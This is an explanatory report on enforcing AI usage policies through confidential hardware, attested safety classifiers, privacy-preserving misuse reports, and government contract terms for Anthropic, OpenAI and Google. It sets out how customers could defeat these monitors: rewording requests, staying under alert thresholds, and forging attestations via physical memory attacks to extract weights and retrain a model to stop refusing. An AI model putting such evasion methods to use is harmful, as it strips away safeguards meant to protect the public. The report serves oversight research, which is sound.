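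With a single setting, the developer has only one configuration to test, needs no staff to judge applications, and can't favour large or well-connected customers. A single setting also avoids verification, which can exclude people for reasons unrelated to their conduct. In September, for example, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, so a vaccine laboratory in Brazil would have had to use one of Anthropic's less capable models for its research.

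A single setting can block permitted users along with barred ones when permission depends on who the user is. The June export controls barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

Verification works best when permission belongs to the organisation. A well-run virology laboratory has a legitimate reason to ask about pathogens, and that reason will probably last. Permission to summarise location records usually depends on the phone's owner, so it has to be checked case by case. Anthropic could confirm that a delivery company was real and that its drivers had agreed to tracking during working hours. This would not stop a manager from later uploading a former girlfriend's records, because the company would still be a verified customer.

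Vetting also doesn't protect against someone who steals an approved customer's password. Anthropic has seen misuse that involved stolen business credentials, which is hard to detect without monitoring.

On its own service, Anthropic can remove a customer from a programme and restore the stricter classifiers immediately. If a laboratory ran the version with looser classifiers on its own servers, Anthropic could revoke the laboratory's permission to use it but would need the laboratory's cooperation to restore the stricter ones.

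## Running policy checks inside confidential hardware

A laboratory that runs a model on its own servers can switch off the safety classifier without the developer noticing. A trusted execution environment (TEE) could prevent this by keeping the weights encrypted until the hardware confirms that the classifier is in place. The machine could then stay with the laboratory, and the developer could receive a report on what the classifier found without reading any prompts. No company appears to sell this whole arrangement yet, although engineers have built or tested most of the parts.

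### The design, step by step

Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) described how a key service can release a model's weights only to approved software. The design below adds a classifier and a reporting program to their design. The customer here is a virology laboratory with its own servers.

1. The developer and the laboratory agree on three pieces of software: the serving code, the classifier and the reporting program. They also fix the settings, such as the score at which the classifier blocks an answer and what the report contains. Each side inspects the code and builds it separately.
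2. The laboratory's machine loads everything into a TEE. Attestation now covers the classifier and the settings as well as the serving code, so if someone has removed the classifier or changed a setting, the key service withholds the weights' key.
3. Scientists send prompts that only the program in the TEE can decrypt. The classifier scores each prompt and answer there, and the serving code blocks those that score too high.
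4. The reporting program keeps a tally. Every week it signs the agreed report with a key that exists only inside the TEE, and sends it to the developer. Nothing else leaves the TEE except the answers, which go to the scientists.
5. After a fixed number of requests, the program stops until the key service renews its permission, which requires an up-to-date report.

Without the last step, the laboratory could throw the reports away, since it controls the network. It also controls the machine's clock, so the program counts requests instead of days. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system at Google, reports that a trusted source of time is hard to get inside a TEE. On an air-gapped network, someone could carry the report out and the renewal in by hand.

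The developer can also force updates by taking an old classifier off the approved list, so that the laboratory has to install the new one before the next renewal. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend withdrawing approval from outdated programs anyway, because an attacker could use a flaw in one to reach the weights. But the laboratory is supposed to inspect new versions before accepting them, so the contract has to specify what happens if it objects.

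A customer also can't avoid the reports by running a second, unlogged copy of the model, because that copy is useless without the key. The laboratory could still send prohibited requests to another company's model.

### What attestation proves

Attestation shows which code started. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that if that code lets an administrator log in remotely, the administrator could change the program afterwards and the original measurement would still look correct. The approved software therefore has to leave out remote login and anything else that would let someone alter it while it runs.

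Attestation also doesn't show that the code works well. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tested a system that lets the operator of an AI agent prove to users that a safety check ran before each answer. They altered the checking code in 10 trials, and the attestation and the answer in 100 trials each. Verification caught every change, but the safety check itself missed 46% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its warnings were wrong.

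The same experiment shows why it matters what runs inside the TEE. The model that judged whether text was unsafe ran on an outside service, and the attested program only sent it requests. Users had proof that the program had requested a verdict, but they had to trust the service to return a genuine one.

It is harder to decide whether customers may inspect the classifier. They have good reason to want to, because a program that searches for questions about weapons could just as easily search for political opinions. The forum post *Auditor in a box* notes that if the classifier is a language model, only the description of what to flag has to change. But a customer with its own copy of the classifier can test it in private until it finds wording that gets through. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own system, which requires the safety check to be open source.

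*Auditor in a box* suggests picking one of several models at random for each check, so that a trick has to work on all of them. The developer could also keep the classifier secret and publish the code around it. Trask and colleagues describe a tool for this that lets secret code call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The laboratory would then know that the classifier could not copy its prompts to the developer. The laboratory still wouldn't know what the classifier detects, so the report would need to be short enough for the laboratory to accept that uncertainty.

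Attestation does not cover what the customer does with an answer. If a detective asks for a summary of someone's location records and the classifier allows it, the TEE does not control what happens to the summary.

AI agents, which act through software tools such as email, are a partial exception. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) presents a prototype that writes a policy for each task, listing the applicable privacy laws and the tools the agent may use. A monitor inside the TEE compares each action with the policy and blocks any that don't match. Such a monitor could stop an agent from emailing the summary to an outsider, but the detective could still copy the text into an email himself. The prototype also relies on a language model to judge whether an action complies with privacy law, and that model can be wrong.

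### Working systems, prototypes and proposals

The closest working system is in Recorder, an app for Google's Pixel phones that transcribes speech. Google wanted to know what people used the app for without reading their transcripts. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) explain in *Toward provably private insights into AI use* that phones encrypt some transcripts from users who have opted in, and that a key service releases the decryption keys only to approved programs in TEEs. A small language model sorts the transcripts into topics, such as reminders and business meetings. Google receives only the number of transcripts in each topic, with random noise added.

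This would be very close to a policy report if the topics were "weapons" and "hacking". However, a customer that breaks the rules has a reason to fool the model, and Recorder's users do not. The system is also limited in scale. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* reports that it runs only on ordinary processors and handles up to about 100,000 transcripts in a batch, so 10 million requests would take around 100 batches.

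Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, answers requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Devices send data only to software that Apple has approved, and Apple publishes that software for outside inspection. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple announced in 2026 that the service would also run in Google's data centres, on hardware from Intel and NVIDIA, with the full protections phased in over the summer. Apple has shown that a company can, on a very large scale, hide prompts from the people who run the servers. But it designed the service to keep no data from requests, and the announcement doesn't mention any report on misuse.

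Cohere sells businesses a product of this kind called Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Security Model* says the product protects prompts and answers even from the infrastructure operator.

The pilot that Trask and colleagues ran is the best test so far of keeping both the weights and the prompts private. Google loaded the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models, into a TEE on its own cloud. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent in safety-test questions that no model had been given before. The design keeps the questions hidden from Google and the weights hidden from AVERI.

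AVERI still had to trust Google in several ways. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect it. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system exactly, and Google's own service checked the attestation. The hardware protection adds less than 5% to the computation, so the project's main bottleneck was lawyers and code reviewers. A developer negotiating a separate policy report with each of 500 customers would probably face the same bottleneck.

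Other prototypes cover narrower tasks. *OpenPcc* (2026) is an open-source system for confidential serving on hardware that anyone can buy. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used a TEE to prove that a model achieved a particular score on a safety test, and designed a way for users to confirm that they were talking to that model. Their TEE had no graphics processor, and the model produced 1.84 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) per second in it, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. The audit tests the model but does not check what customers ask it to do.

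The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes a design, and neither company has said that it runs such a system with a classifier and a report. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, proposes forcing every request through safety filters and audit logging inside TEEs so that nobody has to monitor users' chats. Tetali of OpenAI argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that confidential computing and attestation can support strong safeguards. When OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing in August, it did not say whether the system used either.

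### Counts, alerts and sealed records

The developer and customer have to decide what the reporting program may send. The least revealing option is a count. For example, the developer might learn at the end of a week that the classifier flagged about 14 requests as weapons-related and 3 as hacking. The developer can compare these counts with those from earlier weeks and similar customers, but can't tell which requests were flagged.

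A count also covers only the categories that the developer thought of in advance. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) describes a method that groups conversations by subject and summarizes each group, with noise added to protect individual conversations. A method like this might reveal a use the developer had not anticipated, such as a sudden interest in phone records.

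The second option is for the program to send an alert when the number of flags in a given period passes an agreed threshold. Most customers would then reveal nothing in a normal week. OpenAI's alerts, which tell the company only the category and severity, are similar. But a customer who can inspect the code knows the threshold and can stay just below it.

The third option keeps the evidence in a form that no single party can read. The program encrypts each flagged request and splits the decryption key into two parts, both of which are needed to decrypt it. It might give one part to the developer and the other to an outside auditor. If the developer later has grounds for an investigation, the two can combine their parts and read the request.

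A laboratory that holds one of the parts can also refuse to hand it over. The contract could treat refusal as a breach. Alternatively, the developer and the auditor could hold the two parts, but the laboratory would then have to trust them not to open records without good reason. A third option is to make three parts, any two of which open a record, so that no single party could open a record alone or block the other two.

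*Auditor in a box* describes a variant in which the logs stay encrypted under a key that exists only inside a TEE, so no person ever holds it. Both sides sign a plan that fixes which questions the program may answer about the logs. A question can be as narrow as "Did any conversation ask for help with a nerve agent?", with yes or no as the only possible output. Any other question requires both sides to sign again. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, an abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes the same kind of two-party plan.

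The forum post comes with a working demonstration, but it is far from ready for a real dispute. Anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data, and nobody has seriously tried to break it. The key also depends on one particular chip, so a customer who owned the machine could destroy the evidence by destroying the chip.

| Report | What the developer learns | What it misses | How a customer could defeat it |
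|---|---|---|---|
| Counts with noise | Roughly how many requests the classifier flagged in each category | Which requests they were, and any single serious one | Reword requests to avoid flags |
| Alert above a threshold | That flags passed an agreed number | Everything below that number | Stay below the threshold |
| Sealed records | Nothing at first; the full text if the key holders agree | Facts that are not in the text, such as consent | Refuse to hand over its part of the key |

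### Nine real flags among 10,000

All three reports depend on the classifier, and rare violations are hard to pick out even with a good one. Suppose a customer sends 10 million requests, of which 10 are prohibited. A classifier that detects 90% of prohibited requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of permitted ones would flag about 9 prohibited requests and about 10,000 permitted ones.

real flags = 0.9 × 10 = 9

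false flags = 0.001 × 9,999,990 ≈ 10,000

Only about 1 in 1,100 flags is correct. For half of them to be correct, the classifier could flag no more than about 1 in 1.1 million innocent requests.

A count of flags would not reveal the violations. Even if false flags occurred at random, their number would typically vary by about 100 from one batch of 10 million to the next, so a count of 10,009 would look no different from a count of 10,000. In practice the number would vary more, because false flags come in clusters. A new vaccine project, for example, could produce hundreds in a week.

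Alerts have the same problem. A customer that sends 100,000 requests a day would get about 100 false flags daily, so the developer might set the alert threshold at 130 flags a day. An innocent customer would then trigger an alert every year or two. A customer that sent five prohibited requests every day would trigger two or three a year, so the developer could hardly tell the two apart.

Someone therefore has to review the flagged requests. Reading 10,009 of them at one minute each would take one person about four weeks. But confidential serving is designed to stop outsiders from reading them.

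The customer's own staff can, as in Anthropic's new monitoring system, but that doesn't help if their managers approved the violation.

A second, slower model inside the TEE could also check the flags. If it kept 90% of the real ones and only 1% of the false ones, about 8 real and 100 false flags would remain. If a person were allowed to read these, it would take two hours. These figures assume that the two models make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because both read the same text. If the first model wrongly flags a vaccine researcher's question, the second will often keep the flag.

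*Auditor in a box* proposes an appeals process without human readers. The post argues that if a flag is wrong, evidence of the error must exist somewhere, and the flagged party has a strong incentive to produce it. For instance, a company could have the program in the TEE answer a second question about the same data to show that a suspicious reference to a public figure is actually the name of an internal product. The post concludes that the classifier can be oversensitive because appeals will correct its mistakes.

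That seems too hopeful for a customer with 10,000 false flags. At five minutes per appeal, clearing them all would take more than 800 hours. The process also depends on evidence the program can check. The program could confirm a product name from other documents in the log, but not the signature on a consent form.

With sealed records, an auditor could open a random sample of the flagged requests. A sample of 300 out of 10,009 would have about a 24% chance of including at least one of the nine real violations, while a sample of 300 from all 10 million requests would almost certainly miss all 10 violations. The auditor would also have to read hundreds of innocent prompts to find one violation, and the customer's lawyers may object to that.

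A larger share of flags are correct when violations are common. If 10,000 of the 10 million requests were prohibited, the classifier would raise about 9,000 real flags and 10,000 false ones. These reports are therefore better suited to finding a customer that uses a model mainly for prohibited work than one that asks a few seriously harmful questions. For those few questions, the developer has to rely on the classifier to block the answers when the questions are asked.

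### How noise hides one request but not 40

Even a count can give away a secret. If the laboratory's weekly report usually shows no flags about a certain virus and one week shows one, the developer learns that somebody at the laboratory asked about it. Adding random noise to the count prevents this. The standard method is called differential privacy, and for a simple count it works as follows:

reported count = true count + noise

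The program draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero and makes large values increasingly unlikely. The distribution has a scale of 1/ε, where ε (epsilon) is a number that the two sides choose. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. The chance that the noise exceeds some size t, in either direction, is

e^(−εt)

With ε = 0.5, the scale is 2. The noise exceeds 6 in either direction about 5% of the time and exceeds 10 less than 1% of the time.

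| True number of flags | Range that contains the reported number 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| 0 | −6 to 6 |
| 1 | −5 to 7 |
| 10 | 4 to 16 |
| 40 | 34 to 46 |

The ranges for 0 and 1 are almost the same, so the report reveals very little about any single request. One request can make any given report at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely. If the developer thought there was a 50% chance that a particular request was in the count, the report could raise this to 62% at most. But the developer can still easily tell 40 flags from none, since the chance that noise alone would turn 0 flags into a report of 20 or more is about 1 in 44,000.

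The noise added for privacy is tiny compared with the classifier's mistakes. In the example with 10 million requests, the number of false flags varies by about 100, while the noise is roughly 3. A smaller customer that sends 10,000 requests a week would have about 10 false flags, and the developer would clearly see an increase to 40 with or without the noise.

The protection weakens if the program reports on the same requests repeatedly, because the noise averages out. Two reports with ε = 0.5 together protect only as much as one report with ε = 1. The program therefore has to record how often it has used each request. Cheu and colleagues explain that the key service in Google's system keeps this record in the same protected memory as the decryption keys. An operator that restarted the service to erase the record would also lose the keys and could no longer decrypt the data.

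Noise of scale 2 hides a single flagged request, but not an employee who sent 40. To protect each employee, the program could count at most five flags per person and increase the noise scale to 10. The reported count would then usually fall between 10 and 70 if 40 people each caused one flag. But if one person caused all 40, the program would count only five, which is too few to distinguish from the noise.

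Lagzdin and Ramage present it as a strength of Google's system that the published numbers would not reveal the answer even if an analyst wrote a question meant to single out one user. This suits research on how people use a recording app. But a developer that wants to find one employee using the company's model to plan an attack does need to single out a user, and would have to use alerts or sealed records.

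Noise also protects only the numbers in the report. Someone who watches the machine may still learn something from the length of the encrypted messages or the time the program takes to process them. Cheu and colleagues say their system doesn't yet prevent this.

### When the customer owns the machine

The design assumes that nobody can bypass the hardware's protection. That assumption has become much weaker since 2025 when someone has physical access to the machine.

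*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to the TEE technology in AMD's processors, states that the design's security depends on whoever hosts the machine not attacking it physically. On a partner's cloud, the host is a company such as Amazon or Google, which has a reputation to lose and usually nothing to gain from helping one customer break the rules. When the machine is on the customer's premises, the host is the customer, whose compliance the system is supposed to check.

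*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) summarises two attacks published in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. In both, the attacker attaches a device to the machine's memory and can extract secrets from the area that the TEE is meant to protect. On Intel's TEEs, the attacker can also obtain the key that signs attestations and use it to forge them.

A customer that managed this could defeat every step of the design. It could forge an attestation that an approved classifier was running when none was. The key service would then send the key to the weights, and the customer could decrypt them, retrain the model to stop refusing, and run it anywhere. It could also send the developer weekly reports with valid signatures that showed no flags.

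The customer has to extract the weights only once. If the developer finds out, it can refuse to send that machine more keys, but it can't get the weights back.

These two attacks exploit the way current processors encrypt memory. Sakurai writes that fixing this means changing the processor itself, which he doesn't expect soon. Schnabl and colleagues counted memory encryption as a defence against attackers with physical access, but their paper was published before the two attacks became public. Duddu and colleagues, writing in 2026, exclude physical attacks from what their system is meant to withstand.

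Sakurai proposes checking who holds the machine. An organisation such as a cloud provider signs a certificate for each processor it owns, and the key service checks the certificate along with the attestation. In tests the check took about 5 milliseconds. A forger using a machine in his own office would fail the check because his processor would not have a certificate from the cloud provider. This works well if the developer insists that its model run in a guarded data centre, but it doesn't help with a machine on the customer's premises, where the certificate would only confirm that the customer has the machine.

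Apple takes similar precautions for the machines it uses at Google. It keeps a permanent record of all the hardware. For the most sensitive components, it requires attestation that relies on two independent manufacturers, so breaking one manufacturer's system should not be enough to defeat the attestation. The machines are also in Google's buildings, where Apple's users have no physical access to them.

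A developer could ask for a compromise, such as a locked cage in a data centre that neither side owns, or a sealed machine that the developer's engineers inspect every few months. It could also decide which models it is willing to put at risk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report in which the research organisation RAND calls for TEEs with protection against physical attacks for the models whose theft would be most dangerous. That standard would be hard to meet with current TEEs in a customer's server room.

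How much this matters depends on the customer. A hospital is very unlikely to open up a server and attach equipment to its memory to avoid a safety classifier. For a customer like that, confidential hardware means that disabling the classifier takes specialist skills and a deliberate breach of contract, when otherwise any administrator could do it by changing a setting. An intelligence agency may have the skills, the equipment and a building that no outsider can enter. In that case, the developer would again be relying mostly on the agency's promise not to remove the classifier.

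## Exceptions for government customers

Anthropic's ordinary usage policy bars users from tracking people without their consent, and Anthropic's examples include battlefield management and monitoring in law enforcement investigations. Some government agencies exist largely to do these things, and an intelligence agency that accepted the policy would probably break it almost immediately. Governments therefore negotiate their own terms. Since 2025, the US Department of War has wanted developers to drop their own rules and permit any lawful use.

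### Why governments want different terms

Governments have legal powers that private users lack. An agency with a court order may lawfully intercept a phone call, which would be a crime for a private detective. Anthropic's surveillance rule depends on consent, which the target of a wiretap never gives, so it makes no exception for court orders.

Secrecy is another reason. A business that uses Claude must answer Anthropic's reasonable questions about its use, but the law may forbid an agency from answering them. Even asking can cause offence. An Anthropic executive once raised Claude's use in a military operation with one of the department's software suppliers. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, later cited this among his reasons for calling Anthropic a security risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said that the record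 does not show what concerned the executive, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already told the department that the company had no objection.

Governments also don't want a supplier to judge their operations. In February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over it. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December 2025 meeting to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the company's limits. A commander with ten minutes to decide can't wait for a supplier to answer a call. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions except through its usage policy.

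The department has a reasonable argument, since voters can remove a government but not the managers of an AI company, and an army with eight AI suppliers would struggle to follow eight different sets of rules. Anthropic replied that its limits reflected what the product could do safely. Amodei wrote that they came from the company's understanding of "how these particular models behave", and he offered to help the department move to another supplier. A supplier doesn't really have a veto over a customer that can buy elsewhere, but switching takes time once soldiers depend on a model. The department allowed itself up to six months to replace Claude.

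### How Anthropic's exceptions grew

In 2024 Anthropic offered two Claude 3 models to US intelligence agencies through AWS and announced a short initial list of exceptions to its usage policy for selected agencies. These agencies could use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons. It also limited the exceptions, for the time being, to models at the second-lowest level on its scale of potential danger.

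By January 2026 the exceptions for the Department of War covered much more. The policy for its systems permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, as well as the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It is unclear how many Americans the department could watch before the surveillance counted as "mass".

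The companies that ran Claude for the department had agreed to this policy. Michael described the relevant contract as being between Anthropic and the department's prime contractor, so Anthropic may have had no direct promise from the department about its classified systems.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. The department then designated the company a supply chain risk. A federal judge ruled the designation unlawful in August 2026.

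Anthropic's current usage policy lets the company tailor restrictions to a government's mission and legal powers if it judges the restrictions and safeguards adequate. This replaced a 2024 list of what governments could do, and it gives Anthropic much more room to negotiate. Outsiders can't tell from the policy what exceptions any particular government has obtained.

The mention of safeguards might still limit what Anthropic can agree to. On an air-gapped network, Anthropic can't see the monitor's risk scores or install a new classifier, so it would have to decide whether the model's own refusals and a signed promise were enough.

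### The "any lawful use" instruction

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier. In a memo quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, he told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

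A lawful-use clause changes both the rule and who interprets it. Suppose the department buys two weeks of location records for 1,000 phones in Ohio from a data broker and asks a model where the owners sleep, work and pray. US agencies have bought such data without a warrant, on the theory that a purchase is not a search. Anthropic's general policy would prohibit the analysis because the owners didn't consent. Under a lawful-use clause, the department may run the analysis unless a law forbids it, and the department's own lawyers are the first to decide whether one does, often in secret.

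The developer also needs more evidence to show a breach of a lawful-use clause than of a plain ban on tracking. It has to show that the customer tracked someone and that the tracking was illegal, which may depend on a court order the developer isn't allowed to read.

Anthropic told the department that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". One could argue that Congress should therefore change the law rather than leave companies to fill the gaps by contract. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) pointed out that without new laws, limits in Pentagon contracts could remain open to loopholes and workarounds.

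Other developers accepted the clause. In April, Google agreed to let the department use its models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), which said that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI already had agreements for classified use. By early May, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had also agreed to similar terms, according to Fortune (2026). The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* lists eight companies that will supply its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The list includes SpaceX (which had taken over xAI), Oracle and the start-up Reflection, but not Anthropic.

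Under Google's contract, Tom's Hardware reported, the department "shouldn't" use the system for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". It isn't clear whether the oversight condition applies only to weapons. If it also applies to surveillance, the department could monitor Americans in bulk as long as somebody supervised. The contract also gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions and requires the company to help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

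Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google can still decide which projects to join. Tom's Hardware reported that it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. Withdrawing didn't require Google to monitor prompts, but it can only withdraw from projects it knows about.

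President Trump went further in June with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, it directs national security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act inconsistently with the memorandum's policies. The Council on Foreign Relations takes this to cover companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. On that reading, a developer could lose its contract for enforcing its own policy a few times, even if it was right each time.

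### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, tried to write similar terms for AI systems bought through it. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasted. It would also have barred the system from refusing to carry out an analysis because of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

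The draft did not require suppliers to retrain their models or change the weights, so a supplier could have kept trained refusals, but it would probably have had to switch off a classifier that enforced its usage policy. Its staff could have read government data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to incidents, which would have ruled out most investigations of misuse. If the supplier's own terms conflicted with the clause, the clause would have taken precedence.

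GSA dropped the broad licence after industry objected. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June revision limited the government's use to the purposes and scope of work in each contract. An agency that bought a model to answer letters from the public would have needed a new or amended contract to use it for surveillance.

The final version took effect on October 19 as a "class deviation", a policy that applies while GSA prepares a formal rule. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the changes since June and does not mention a return of the broad licence. The clause still overrides conflicting company terms, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A company's ban on surveillance might still apply, because it would conflict with the clause only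 if the clause or the contract gave the agency a right to conduct that surveillance.

The final clause may be a bigger obstacle to using usage data. It defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how it works, or support a material inference about its non-public activities, workloads or methods. A record showing a jump from 2,000 to 200,000 requests a night fits this definition. A developer that receives such a record to run the service may not be free to use it to investigate the agency.

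The government can suspend its use of a model at any time, and a supplier has seven days to report a change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails. The government may also test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said the GSA clause leaves officials a little room to pressure suppliers, though much less than the earlier drafts did (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

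Anthropic still supplies civilian agencies. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported on October 27 that a new deal gives agencies 40% off Claude with no minimum purchase.

### The words of OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Department of War on February 27, 2026, the day the department broke with Anthropic. OpenAI published extracts the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and claimed that the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

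OpenAI announced three "red lines". The contract begins by allowing "all lawful purposes", and the restrictions that follow are narrower than the red lines.

| OpenAI's red line | What the February contract prohibited | What that left open |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | "Unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information | Monitoring under some constraint, and data that anyone can buy |
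| No directing of autonomous weapons | Independently directing them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Weapons for which no rule requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | Taking over decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules | Decisions for which no rule requires approval |

The weapons restriction depends heavily on department policy. OpenAI's contract cites the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which requires designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't use "human control" as its standard, and what is appropriate varies with the weapon. When the department updated the directive in 2023, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular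 weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). A department lawyer could argue that the restriction bars very little.

OpenAI and the department improved the surveillance restriction on March 2 by adding two sentences. The first bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, "consistent with applicable laws". In the second, the department accepts that this ban covers deliberate tracking with personal data it has bought. The department could no longer use the system to analyse the 1,000 phones in Ohio, at least if their owners were Americans.

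The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may still let the department collect Americans' conversations while monitoring foreigners. Suppose the department monitors a man in Jordan who phones his cousin in Ohio every week. OpenAI's model transcribes both sides of the calls, but the department can say it was monitoring only the man in Jordan. If it monitors 100,000 foreigners, it may collect the words of many Americans without intending to monitor any of them. The amendment also gives little protection to people who are not US persons, a legal term that excludes most tourists and foreign students.

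The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services under this agreement and would need a new one to do so. OpenAI can check this more easily than a rule about intentions because it can see which organisations have accounts.

### The technical safeguards

OpenAI's better argument is about architecture. It criticised other developers for loosening their models' safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. This fairly describes how Anthropic supplied Claude Gov. OpenAI relies on three arrangements that Anthropic did not have on the department's systems.

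The department can use OpenAI's models only in the cloud. OpenAI won't install them on "edge" devices, such as the computer inside a drone, and argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. That is probably true of a drone that has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets from surveillance footage and send them to a weapon with a working connection. Just Security notes that the term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, so the department and OpenAI might disagree on whether such a system counts.

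OpenAI says it also runs its own classifiers and has "full discretion" over them. It can presumably block a request for help with a nerve agent as easily on a classified network as on its public service. Surveillance is harder to recognise from the text alone. A classifier could flag lists of addresses in Ohio, but those might come from the department's own payroll.

OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the department. They can ask what a project is for, which no classifier can do. However, the government grants the clearances, and a clearance doesn't entitle anyone to see every secret project. The engineers are also there to help the department, so reporting it may be awkward for them.

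OpenAI's cleared employees could also read only a fraction of the traffic. GenAI.mil users sent tens of millions of prompts in five months, an average of at least 130,000 a day. If OpenAI's models on the classified network received as many, ten cleared employees who each read 500 prompts a day would see less than 4% of the total.

### Can OpenAI "independently verify" its limits?

OpenAI says its architecture will let it "independently verify" that the department does not cross the red lines. It can verify some things this way, including whether its models run in the cloud, perhaps which units use them, and whether its classifiers are on.

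OpenAI can't verify much about the department's purpose, because the evidence of whom it was targeting is mostly in government files, which OpenAI sees only if the government shares them. OpenAI hasn't published who receives the classifiers' results or whether its staff may report a violation to managers who lack a clearance. "Detect some violations" would be more accurate than "independently verify".

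The June presidential memorandum may also limit OpenAI's discretion. According to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft, agencies must guarantee, by contract or other means, that no vendor can "disable, degrade, or modify" a system in use without federal knowledge and approval. If OpenAI updated a classifier to block bulk searches of American addresses, the department could say the update modified or degraded the system. OpenAI signed its agreement before the memorandum, but a renewal or a new contract would probably have to address this requirement.

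Amodei was much harsher in an internal memorandum, which The Information published and the court order describes. He called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and much of the two parties' messaging "straight up lies". He wrote it before the March amendment, about a rival that had just won the customer Anthropic was losing. OpenAI's published answer is that several layers are better than a usage policy alone, which is surely true for detection.

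### Would a change in the law loosen the limits?

OpenAI says in its announcement that later changes to the law would not expand what the contract permits, because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today".

The published extracts support this only in part. They cite one rule by date, the weapons directive of January 25, 2023, in a sentence about testing systems before use. The restriction on directing weapons is in a different sentence, which cites "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. If the department stopped requiring human control of some weapon, the restriction would arguably stop applying to that weapon.

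The surveillance provisions cite the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. Congress has amended both laws many times, and lawyers normally use these names, including the years, to refer to the current versions. The contract also refers to "applicable" law and directives, which could mean whichever are in force at any given time.

OpenAI has some legal support, because courts often presume that a contract refers to the law in force when the parties signed it. The full contract may also contain a sentence that fixes the rules as they stood at signing. Without one, the department could reasonably argue that its obligations change with the law.

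The weapons directive may soon test this. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the June memorandum orders the department to rewrite the directive. Crowell & Moring gives the deadline as 90 days, which fell in early September. If the new version shortened the tests weapons must pass, OpenAI could insist on the 2023 tests, because the contract names the 2023 version. If the new version also allowed certain drones to select and attack targets without a human, OpenAI would have to rely on the undated sentence, and might lose.

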